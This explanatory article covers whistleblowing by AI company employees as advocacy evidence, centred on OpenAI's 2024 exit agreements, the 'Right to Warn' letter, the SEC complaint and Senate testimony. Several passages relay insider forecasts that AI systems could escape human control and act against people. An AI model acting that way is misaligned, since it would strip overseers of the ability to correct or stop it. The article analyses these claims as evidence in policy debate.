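# Whistleblowing and insider testimony by AI company employees as evidence in advocacy

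## What insider testimony is and why campaigns use it

Insider testimony is a public account of a company's conduct, or of the risks it is running, by someone who works there or used to. Insiders may testify under oath before a legislature or post on social media. In artificial intelligence, the practice dates mainly from 2024, when employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind began to warn the public about their employers in open letters, resignation statements and hearings. Employees of Anthropic have since done the same. All three are frontier AI companies, meaning they develop the most capable general AI models. Campaigners for stricter rules on AI use this testimony much as human rights organisations use the accounts of abuse victims, although AI insiders usually describe a danger rather than an injury.

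### What outsiders cannot see

Anyone can try a chatbot that an AI company has released, but hardly anyone outside the company can try a model still in development, read the safety tests it chose not to publish, or sit in on the meeting where managers decided that the results were good enough. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this the basis of an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the various risks are. They added that the companies had only weak duties to share any of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

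The signers had some interest in saying so, since the argument makes people like them important. But outsiders who tried to measure the gap found a large one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they told the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, cites the index's average disclosure scores of 47 percent on risks, 31 percent on what developers do to reduce them, and 15 percent on effects after release. The report observes that most of what anyone knows about these companies' practices is what the companies deliberately disclosed. It treats disclosure by employees as happening only in exceptional circumstances.

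In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article from about 2019, Katyal argued that trade secrecy keeps people from finding out how algorithms treat them. One of her examples was a complaint that Facebook's advertising tools let employers show job advertisements to men only. The lawyers had trouble finding plaintiffs because users cannot know which advertisements they are not seeing. Katyal proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers as one remedy. She pointed to Christopher Wylie, formerly of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, who described how the firm had harvested roughly 50 million Facebook profiles. Wylie risked liability for breaking his nondisclosure agreements, and a series of federal inquiries followed his disclosures.

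Insiders can report only what people inside the company know. Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers, working alone, can fully understand their technology's risks, and they want independent evaluators partly because there are more of them and their backgrounds are more varied. So an employee's account of a test the company ran may be very good evidence about the result, but it is much weaker evidence about harms that nobody at the company looked for, or about decisions made by teams the employee doesn't work with.

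### Four acts that the press calls whistleblowing

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about the technology. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, both appeared under headlines that called Coxon a whistleblower. In stricter usage a whistleblower is an insider who discloses suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, and the law protects only some of the people who do that. The press applies the word to at least four different acts:

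- **Reporting a breach of law.** An employee tells a regulator or a manager that the company has broken a statute or a regulation. An investigator can then compare the account with the company's documents and with the rule.
- **Disclosing a lawful danger.** An employee reveals facts about something hazardous that no law forbids. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the steps in its own safety policy. Documents could settle whether that happened, but not how much it mattered.
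- **Resigning in public.** An employee leaves and gives concerns about the employer as the reason, with or without revealing new facts. If leaving costs the speaker a lot of money, that is evidence of sincerity. It is not evidence that the speaker is right.
- **Giving an expert opinion or forecast.** An insider predicts, for example, that companies will lose control of their AI systems, so that people can no longer correct or stop systems that act against their interests. Inside knowledge may inform the forecast, but no leaked document could confirm it, and experts elsewhere can dispute it.

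Older employment law works best for reports of lawbreaking. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code bars employers from punishing workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), ranked it as the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies, but identified its main gap as the lack of protection for someone who discloses a serious public safety risk that involves no violation of law. This gap is very large for AI because, as Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* put it, the risks that worried the signers of the 2024 letter "weren't illegal yet".

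A single statement often combines several of these acts, and it helps to assess them separately. The 2024 letter complained that confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing their concerns, which is a claim about contracts that a reporter can check. It also warned that loss of control over AI systems could result in human extinction, which is a forecast. Proof that the contracts existed is almost no evidence for the forecast. At most, it gives readers some reason to think that the signers are careful people. Three well-known computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, also endorsed the letter, but they contributed expert opinion rather than eyewitness testimony about OpenAI.

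### Information politics

The best-known account of how campaigns use evidence is *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink. It covers networks of activists who work across national borders on causes such as human rights and the environment. Keck and Sikkink call one of these networks' main activities information politics. A Carnegie Endowment (2000) report on a lecture by Sikkink repeats their definition of it as the ability to "quickly and credibly generate politically usable information" and get it to where it will have most effect. This information includes facts and figures as well as testimony, a first-person account that turns a remote problem into something a named person went through or saw.

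Keck and Sikkink described three other tactics alongside it. In symbolic politics, campaigners use a striking event or story to explain a situation to people far away from it. Leverage politics means getting a stronger party, such as a government or a big investor, to pressure the target. Accountability politics means holding the target to its public commitments. An employee who shows that a company ignored its own safety policy supplies material for accountability politics, intentionally or not.

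Most of Keck and Sikkink's campaigners dealt with abuses happening far away, whereas the harms that AI campaigners fear most lie in the future and may never happen, so witnesses are harder to find. Insiders partly fill this gap. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the audience for Coxon's posts at 100 million people. Few of them could have followed a technical argument about AI safety, but all of them could understand that someone had quit the company in alarm after three years there.

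It is unclear how much an audience of that size helps a campaign. In her May 2000 lecture, Sikkink argued that communications technology sustains and speeds up activist networks but does not drive them. The committed activists she had studied got involved through personal contact and trust, and she knew of no network that had started solely on the internet. An audience member offered Chechnya as an example. Information about human rights violations there was plentiful online, but Russian organisations had not managed to link up with international ones, and governments came under no effective pressure. Others at the lecture thought Sikkink was underrating the internet, which they believed had given campaigns enough scale to shift the balance of power between states and everyone else. They were all arguing before social media existed, but Sikkink's point still suggests looking at whether any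 organisation with access to legislators took up the testimony, not just at how many people viewed it.

Campaigns also choose which testimony to use. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005) noted that scholars regard human rights organisations both as principled and as savvy interest groups that make the most of scarce resources. Keck and Sikkink described activists who "conduct public relations", and warned that people can lose control of their stories as a campaign retells them. For example, an AI researcher may make a narrow complaint about rushed testing and a hedged guess about the long-term future in the same interview, and the guess is likely to spread further, probably without the hedge.

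### Exit and voice

An employee who thinks the company is doing something dangerous can leave, or can stay and object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. He thought economists paid attention to exit (the customer who shops elsewhere) and political scientists to voice (the citizen who protests), although customers can also complain and union members can quit a badly led union. In 1980 he described a large part of the book as an attempt to persuade readers of the value of voice, which can complement exit, and sometimes replace it, as a way of getting a failing organisation to recover.

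Hirschman made two further observations in the book that bear on AI companies. The people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, so the organisation loses its best critics. Leaving also does not free anyone from a harm that affects everybody. Parents who move their children to a private school still have to live in a society shaped by the public schools. Hirschman argued that the real choice in such cases is whether to fight from inside or from outside. A safety researcher who believes that AI could kill everyone faces this choice, and a public resignation makes sense because it combines exit with voice.

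Coxon left Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), kept his job and replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger's reply provides some corroboration, but he was mostly supporting a judgement, and two people who have worked at the same company may share assumptions as well as information.

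Most concerns that employees raise never reach the public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) points out that safety researchers, evaluators and red-teamers (people who attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses) raise concerns as a routine part of their work. Lawyers call this duty speech. An employer can argue that these employees were just doing their jobs and so don't qualify as whistleblowers. The guide urges legislators to rule that argument out. Without such a rule, the employees who know most about a danger might have the weakest claim to protection.

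The signatures on the 2024 letter suggest how risky it felt to speak while still employed. Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. Anonymity may well have been prudent, but it makes testimony much less useful to a campaign, because readers cannot look up an anonymous signer's job or ask a follow-up question.

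### Contracts and equity

Employees at these companies also have to consider their contracts. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's non-public information, such as an unpublished test result. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even if they use only public information. Part of their pay is equity, a share in the company that they typically earn in instalments over several years. Equity is vested once they have earned it under the terms of employment, and any unvested equity normally lapses when they leave.

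In May 2024, Kelsey Piper, a Vox reporter who had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, wrote that it forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all of their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars. Within a week, OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and had promised not to cancel any vested units, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

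That threat differs from what happened to Coxon, though the Axios headline that he "gave up his equity" makes the two easy to confuse. According to Kanchwala's article, Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. His willingness to give up pay he had nearly earned is some evidence of how strongly he felt. OpenAI's leavers stood to lose pay they had already earned, which is more revealing about the employer.

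Confidentiality terms can discourage even fairly discreet conversations. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether companies follow their own safety policies, lists fear of breaching a contract among the reasons staff might withhold information from reviewers the company itself invited. LawAI adds that companies can use contracts to neutralise whistleblower statutes.

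Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements affect what sort of evidence reaches the public. A former employee bound only by a confidentiality agreement can say that she is frightened but cannot describe the test result that frightened her. This is probably one reason so much insider testimony consists of resignation statements and forecasts, the two kinds that are hardest to check. Under a non-disparagement agreement, she cannot even say that she is frightened if saying so amounts to criticism. The silence of other former employees is therefore poor evidence that they disagree with those who speak.

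Three questions apply to each of the cases from 2024 onwards. Is the account credible, given the documents, other witnesses and later events? Was the speaker protected, in law and in practice, against retaliation, meaning dismissal, loss of pay or other punishment for raising a concern? Did the testimony lead to a change in a contract, a company's policy or a statute? A case can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, OpenAI gave up its exit terms under pressure from the press, at a time when, as Tech Policy Press noted, the law gave little protection to the people who had defied them.

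## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter of 2024

Since at least 2017, OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. From 2019, those who refused also risked losing their vested equity. These terms became public in May 2024, after two of the company's most senior safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in the same week. Leike at first said publicly only that he had resigned, and other former employees weren't explaining what was going on either. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, Piper (2024) traced the silence to OpenAI's exit paperwork.

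### What a leaver had to sign

Piper's second article for Vox, on 22 May, came with copies of the documents. The process went roughly like this:

1. Employees often earned most of their pay in equity, and tended to assume that vested units were theirs for good, like salary already paid. But under the incorporation documents of the company that handled the equity, a leaver's vested units would vanish unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days.
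2. On leaving, they received a separation letter that repeated this condition. A release is ordinarily just a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job.
3. OpenAI's release went much further. Besides the lifelong ban on criticism, signers promised not to interfere with the company's relationships with staff, investors and suppliers, according to the LessWrong post, and accepted liability for all damages if they broke these terms.
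4. Another clause required them to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". Even telling a reporter "I can't comment, I signed something" would have been a breach.
5. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When people asked for more time to see a lawyer, OpenAI representatives pushed back and warned them that not signing could affect their equity.
6. One man who declined to sign and got legal advice then received a different threat. OpenAI told him that he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional events at which people who hold shares in a private company can sell them.

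The threat about tender offers was probably the more effective of the two. Cancelling someone's equity risks a lawsuit, but a company that controls every sale can make the equity worthless in practice just by excluding them from tender offers, and can still truthfully say that it has never taken any equity back.

Contracts normally require each side to give the other something. In return for a lifetime of silence, OpenAI gave only equity that the employee had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a Californian employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) describes a conversation with someone who drafts employment agreements for a living and who had got in touch to argue that most of this was standard practice. Even that person thought a seven-day deadline was seriously wrong. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always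 extended the deadline when people challenged it, which suggests that it was meant to get a quick signature from those who didn't.

The LessWrong post estimated that over 500 people may have signed. The figure is rough because it came from an incomplete list of former staff, which was corrected after several people replied that they had never signed. The main concern it raised was that some people on the list had gone on to evaluate AI systems or advise governments, including at the American and British AI safety institutes. Someone who judges AI companies for a government shouldn't have a private reason to avoid criticising one of them. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the post overstated the non-interference clause. He thought the clause was meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships, and did not forbid everything that might harm the company.

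It is less clear how much criticism the agreements prevented. One signer commented under the post that the financial penalties had never affected their decisions, and that according to more recent legal advice the agreement was probably unenforceable. The signer put more blame on ordinary confidentiality agreements, the informal ways AI companies can make life difficult for critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to look like neutral experts. This is only one person's recollection, but that person had good reason to resent the agreement. The exit terms may therefore explain less of the silence than Piper's first article suggested.

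### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022, where his job included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman, the chief executive, that the company should "pivot to safety". According to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted, Kokotajlo said Altman had claimed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

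He then refused to sign the release. He estimated that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth. TIME's short profile *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million.

Accounts differ on whether he lost the money. Piper's first article reported that he had to surrender it, while the New York Times wrote a few weeks later that he had been prepared to forfeit it. Between the two reports, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. If that was true, Kokotajlo kept his equity. But he could not have known this in April, so his refusal is still good evidence that he meant what he said.

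Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the exit papers left him free to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal what he had seen there, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. The LessWrong post names three other former employees who were free of the exit terms, either because they had declined to sign or because OpenAI had never asked them to, so Mowshowitz may be overstating when he claims that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. But Kokotajlo confirmed his refusal in public, which gave Piper's story a named witness.

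### The apology and the release

Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. In a message that leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for how long it had gone on.

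The documents make it hard to believe that OpenAI's leaders did not know about these terms. Kwon had signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. In April 2023, Altman had signed incorporation documents that gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and let it choose who could take part in tender offers. Altman may not have read every page, but Mowshowitz argues that lawyers would not add such unusual clauses without consulting anyone. When Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, Kwon sent an apology that did not answer the question.

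OpenAI's conduct after it noticed the problem looks worse, whatever Altman knew. Mowshowitz reports that the company dated its discovery to February, earlier than Kwon's message implied. OpenAI kept using the old terms after either date and stopped only when the press found out. One release signed by Lightcap is dated 29 April.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to release them from the non-disparagement terms. Bloomberg reported one exception, for agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Some of the emails said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, and Mowshowitz pointed out that companies can change their intentions. Others released people only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One recipient wanted to announce the release but noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so saying "I have been released"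 would breach it. This person asked the human resources department for permission and got it. When the LessWrong post appeared, only five people had publicly reported being released, but others may have received the email, noticed the same problem and kept quiet.

The company also still controlled share sales. It told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price as everyone else, but CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported that they typically got to sell months after current staff. It also reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million worth of shares, while current staff could sell $10 million. In June 2024 OpenAI changed its policy to treat both groups equally. The company also withdrew a provision that some feared would let it forcibly buy back shares at "fair market value", which,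 according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI officially put at zero.

Later events suggest that the changes were real. Fortune (2024) reported in December that OpenAI had loosened its rules for a new tender offer after earlier criticism. In April 2025, according to Fortune (2025), twelve former employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it. It seems unlikely that twelve people would have done this under the old terms.

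### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

Press coverage had led OpenAI to change the contracts, but it couldn't penalise the company for having used them. In June 2024 one or more anonymous insiders filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, followed it with a letter to the SEC's chair on 1 July. The Associated Press obtained a copy of the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, and reported on it in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

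The complaint relied on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the SEC about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement to prevent such contact, or threatening to enforce it, counts as impeding. The rule matters here because it also reaches private companies such as OpenAI, as Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) explained. Kohn alleged four violations:

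- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves secret, so nobody could show the illegal terms to a regulator.
- Employees had to give up any reward, although Congress created these payments to encourage people to report.

Such a case needs very little testimony, because an investigator can compare the contract with the rule without judging how dangerous AI is or whether the complainant is reliable. Kohn also argued that OpenAI's corrections in May were no defence. In 2015 the SEC had sanctioned KBR, an engineering company, over a restrictive confidentiality statement, even though KBR agreed to correct the wording and contact the employees who had signed it. In January 2024 J.P. Morgan had paid $18 million for breaking the same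 rule. Kohn wanted OpenAI to pay a fine too, and to tell all current and former staff that the old terms were void.

It is unclear whether this led to any action by the SEC. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, Kohn said the agency had responded, but the newspaper could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. The SEC appears never to have announced a fine or an order against OpenAI over the agreements. That doesn't clear the company, because a regulator can drop a case for many reasons without explaining why.

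The complaint had a more visible effect in Congress. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask for the revised contracts and for details of any SEC investigation since 2023. The letter also asked how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. Any such requests would suggest that staff believed they needed the company's consent. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reported that five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sent their own questions about the employee agreements.

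### Who signed the letter, and what they argued

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff. It had 13 signatories:

| Company | Still employed | Had left |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 (all anonymous) | 7 (2 anonymous) |
| Google DeepMind | 1 (named) | 1 (named) |

The letter addresses AI companies in general but draws mostly on experience at OpenAI. Nobody signed as a current employee of Anthropic, although one signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, used to work there.

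Two former OpenAI employees still withheld their names. They may have been covered by the exception for mutual agreements, or worried about share sales, which OpenAI did not open to former employees on equal terms until later that month. They may equally have been thinking of future employers. Whatever their reasons, the release of 23 May had not made everyone feel safe.

The signers doubted that all AI companies would volunteer what they knew about the risks. Companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and the signers did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to overcome them. The passage doesn't name OpenAI, but readers would have thought of it. OpenAI's non-profit board was supposed to control the company, but after it dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days and most of the board's members were gone. The signers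 concluded that, with weak boards and no effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. This argument explicitly depends on the lack of government oversight, so it would lose some force if governments started to inspect AI companies properly.

The signers also objected that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal activity but not of lawful dangers. A federal rule protected an OpenAI employee who told the SEC about an unlawful contract clause. The same employee would probably have had no such protection for telling a journalist that a model had done alarmingly well on a test of dangerous abilities. Kohn advised AI workers to take safety concerns to the SEC or the commodity markets regulator, but that works best where a danger can also be treated as a financial matter, for example because the company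 has misled its investors about it.

Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the group without charge, argued that employees are "an important line of safety defence" and that fear of punishment would silence them. Lessig had previously advised Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower. The older approach has some merit, however, because a court can decide whether a company broke a statute much more easily than whether an employee was right to be frightened. A law that protects warnings about lawful dangers needs some other way to separate serious warnings from ordinary disagreements about the product.

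Some readers found the signers' evidence thin. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the New York Times report, about a test of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and that Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements prevented the signers from saying more. This is plausible, but people who had nothing more to say could give the same explanation.

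The New York Times raised a different concern, that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios about AI. Kokotajlo put the probability that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70 percent. A reader may reasonably discount that forecast, or at least look for others from outside the movement. But the ties are irrelevant to the complaint about contracts, which OpenAI had already conceded.

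### The four principles

The signers asked companies to commit to four things:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". A company could do most of this by deleting clauses and releasing past signers in a document that binds it. The word "hindering" seems to cover share sales as well as cancellation, so the company would also have to give up any power to exclude critics from tender offers.
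2. A verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise. This requires building something. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees can check for themselves that the company is unable to identify them, which points towards a system that an outsider runs. Even then, a report about a test that only four people worked on will more or less identify its author.
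3. A culture of open criticism, in which employees may raise concerns about risks in public as well as with the board, regulators or the independent organisation, provided that trade secrets and other intellectual property are "appropriately protected". The company would have to rewrite its confidentiality agreement so that employees could tell in advance what they may talk about. Outsiders could check the wording of the agreement, though hardly the culture.
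4. No retaliation against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Here the company would have to promise not to sue, dismiss or financially punish someone for a disclosure that its own contracts forbid.

The first principle protects only criticism related to risk, so it is narrower than the release OpenAI had already announced in May, which covered criticism of any kind. The second requires the most from companies, and much of the fourth depends on it.

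### Going public when other channels fail

Most of the dispute is about the fourth principle, which a company has obvious grounds to resist. Its staff know training methods that may be worth billions of dollars. Publishing a warning that the company guards its models badly would tell thieves where to look, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous task could teach people to do the task. No one can take back a disclosure that turns out to be mistaken. The principle also leaves open who decides that the other processes have "failed". In practice, this would be the employee, who has just failed to persuade the company.

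The letter's third principle has an exception for trade secrets, but the fourth does not repeat it. The signers accepted only that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily" and that, once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, the letter says, employees should be free to report their concerns to the public. The signers were asking for such a process because they thought none existed, so a literal reading allowed staff to go straight to the press in June 2024. This may have been deliberate, because it gives a company that dislikes leaks a good reason to create the process.

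Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, then unreleased. The two companies had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval, and that when the board found out, it did nothing to stop the wider launch. When the report appeared, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw disputed the account, saying the tests had not used any OpenAI models.

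On Kokotajlo's account, an internal safeguard had failed, which is the situation the fourth principle describes. The disclosure did little commercial harm because it revealed which approval was missing but nothing about how GPT-4 worked. But Kokotajlo was repeating what other people had told him, and readers had no way to tell whether he or Shaw was right. An independent body with access to the board's records could probably have settled the matter quickly, without publishing anything about the product.

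So the principle is reasonable for information about conduct, such as whether a company ran a test, followed its own procedure, or ignored a result. The public can use this information, and there is little risk that it will help a thief. The principle is much harder to defend for technical details, and the signers would have had a stronger case if they had drawn that distinction. Copying the trade secrets exception into the fourth principle would not have worked, because a company could then call almost any embarrassing fact a trade secret.

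The signer who commented under the LessWrong post described one way to get some of the benefit with less leaking. Companies would mark certain public statements, such as a promise to pause development when a model reaches a given level of ability. Employees could then anonymously attach caveats or contradictions, which the company would have to display next to the statement. Readers would learn that somebody inside disagreed, but they could not tell how well informed that person was.

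The letter did not name the independent organisation, and in 2024 many of the people with the right expertise had worked at the companies in question. Judging by the list of former OpenAI staff, some of those who had moved into evaluation and government might have signed lifelong promises not to criticise the company. An organisation that received reports about OpenAI would first have had to ask its own staff whether they had signed such a promise, and anyone who had would have breached the contract's secrecy clause by saying so.

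### How the companies answered

OpenAI replied politely but made no new commitments. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. Held added that employees already had ways to express concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The newspaper's report contained no response from Google DeepMind or Anthropic, although the signers had addressed all the leading companies.

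OpenAI came closest to meeting the first principle. It had removed the non-disparagement terms from its standard paperwork before the letter appeared, and it changed the rules on share sales a few weeks afterwards. The exception for mutual agreements remained, and it was still unclear whether an email could bind the company. The letter probably deserves little credit for these changes, since Piper's articles had already forced the larger concession, and CNBC reported that current and former employees had also been complaining about the sales rules.

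The hotline met at most part of the second principle. Held described it as anonymous, but the signers had asked for anonymity that employees could verify, and for a way to reach regulators and outside experts as well as the company. In the statement, Held offered only general support for debate on the third principle and did not address the fourth. Companies showed little sign of granting these demands voluntarily, and legislators later took up some of them.

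## Insiders before the US Senate and in the fight over California's SB 1047, 2024

The companies had conceded little to the "Right to Warn" signers. In August and September 2024, two of them, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, took their argument to legislators instead. Saunders testified before the US Senate, and both men campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have protected employees who reported dangerous AI models to the state.

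### Four witnesses under oath

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law had already held five hearings on AI in that Congress (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that people from the technology industry dominated the 2023–24 series. For the sixth, on 17 September 2024, the subcommittee called three former employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta and a former member of OpenAI's board.

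*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records what the witnesses and senators said. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in their rosy predictions. The new witnesses had a smaller financial interest, but they weren't disinterested. David Evan Harris advised a group that was promoting AI bills in California, and Helen Toner had left OpenAI's board after its failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman. All four testified under oath, which gives witnesses a strong reason not to lie about what happened at work but doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

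### Saunders on security and timing

Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI as a member of technical staff. He worked on the team later called Superalignment, which studied how to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. His most specific claim in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) was that for "long periods of time" OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

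He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model. He also did not say how long the periods lasted or whether OpenAI had since fixed the problem, and by then he had been gone for seven months. Still, as an engineer, he was well placed to know what engineers could access, and OpenAI's security records could confirm or refute his claim. No senator asked him a follow-up question about it.

When Blumenthal, the subcommittee's Democratic chair, asked about incentives, Saunders said OpenAI prized what it called research velocity and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow researchers down. He described a similar approach to testing, in which the company told customers when a product would ship and only then worked out how much safety work it could fit in. He added that the Superalignment team no longer existed and that its leaders and many key researchers had resigned after struggling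 to get resources.

He made two separate statements about timing:

- **In writing and in his opening remarks**, he thought it "plausible" that a company could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) "in as little as three years". He was using OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- **At the end of the hearing**, he put "at least a 10% chance" on something that could be catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He added that it would probably take longer.

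The 10 percent is the chance of danger, not of AGI itself, and neither statement is a prediction that AGI would arrive by 2027. Saunders said that many people inside OpenAI talked in similar terms. This is first-hand evidence of what they believed, but it doesn't show that they were right.

He also cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced a few days before. It had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, and it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Saunders had left OpenAI long before the announcement, so he was presumably relying here on what the company had published. He had trained for the same competition for years, which made the example vivid, but any informed outsider could have given it.

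### Toner on the board's view

From 2021 to November 2023, Helen Toner sat on the non-profit board that governs OpenAI while working at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

Blumenthal asked what she had in mind. Toner, who was still bound by confidentiality, gave two examples that she said the press had already reported. Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the deployment safety board it shared with OpenAI. After she had left, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, amid concerns inside the company that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments.

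The first example is the story Kokotajlo had told the New York Times at second hand in June, which a Microsoft spokesman had disputed. When Hawley reminded Toner that she had accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about safety processes, she said the India launch was one of the things she had been thinking of. Her answer is stronger evidence than another retelling, since a director is well placed to know what the board heard about a breach. But she did not explain how she had learned of it, so her answer may not be fully independent of Kokotajlo's account.

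Hawley then read Altman's assurance to the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before each release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner said that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way, but that the real question was how much was enough and who decided. Asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she said it depended on how fast its research progressed. She could have used either question to attack Altman, and her restraint makes the rest of her testimony more credible.

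Toner's main subject was the gap between what AI companies' staff expected and what policymakers thought those staff expected. Many insiders thought human-level AI could be built within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be built within one to three. Toner was relaying other people's estimates, and said she did not know how long there was to prepare. Her account of what insiders believed was sound, because in later evidence to the House of Representatives, CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, she could quote the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind giving similarly short timelines in public.

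### Mitchell and Harris on incentives

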